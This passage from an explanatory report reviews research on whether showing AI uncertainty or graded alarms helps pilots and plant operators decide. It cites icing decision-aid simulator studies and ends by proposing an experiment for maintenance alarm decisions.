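In an emergency, operators may not have time to consult anyone. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which concerns explosive gas leaks, recommends that they act conservatively when uncertainty is high and trigger a safety barrier rather than wait. A separate emergency shutdown system remains the last protection. This is sensible for hydrogen, but if a plant stopped a pump every time its model's predictions were uncertain, it would soon have the false-alarm problem again.

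### Do people use stated uncertainty well?

The best evidence comes from pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) asked 30 flight instructors to fly 28 landing approaches each in a simulator. A decision aid based on a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. All of the pilots knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw a continuously updated display of its current confidence.

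Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. But a pilot finds out within seconds whether a response to ice is working, whereas a maintenance crew may wait weeks to learn whether an alarm was right.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches with or without an icing aid. Accurate information from the aid helped them, but with inaccurate information they did worse than pilots who had no aid. The harm was greatest when the aid told them what to do instead of describing the ice. Stating high confidence in wrong advice could plausibly increase the harm.

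A simpler way to show uncertainty is to grade the alarms, such as "possible fault" and "probable fault". *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* cites research in which systems with three levels, including no alarm, helped people make more accurate decisions than ordinary alarms did. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that student pilots using a warning system for nearby air traffic gained nothing from a third level.

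No published experiment seems to test whether maintenance crews or plant operators make better decisions when alarms come with calibrated probabilities. The Idaho tests come closest. The two users acted on a fouling warning only once, when the model's confidence was above 90%. Under the cost rule, waiting for 90% makes sense only if needless maintenance costs nine times as much as missed fouling. The users may not have believed the stated confidence, or they may have wanted near certainty before acting. Calibrated probabilities would help users who doubted the stated confidence, once they had seen enough results to check the calibration, but users who wanted near certainty would also need to know the costs.

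An experiment could separate these effects. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) describes a suitable design, tested with 445 people. One group saw no AI prediction, one saw only the prediction, and one saw the prediction with its uncertainty. A plant could run the same comparison on old alarms whose causes it already knows, and add a fourth group that also sees what an inspection and a missed fault would cost.
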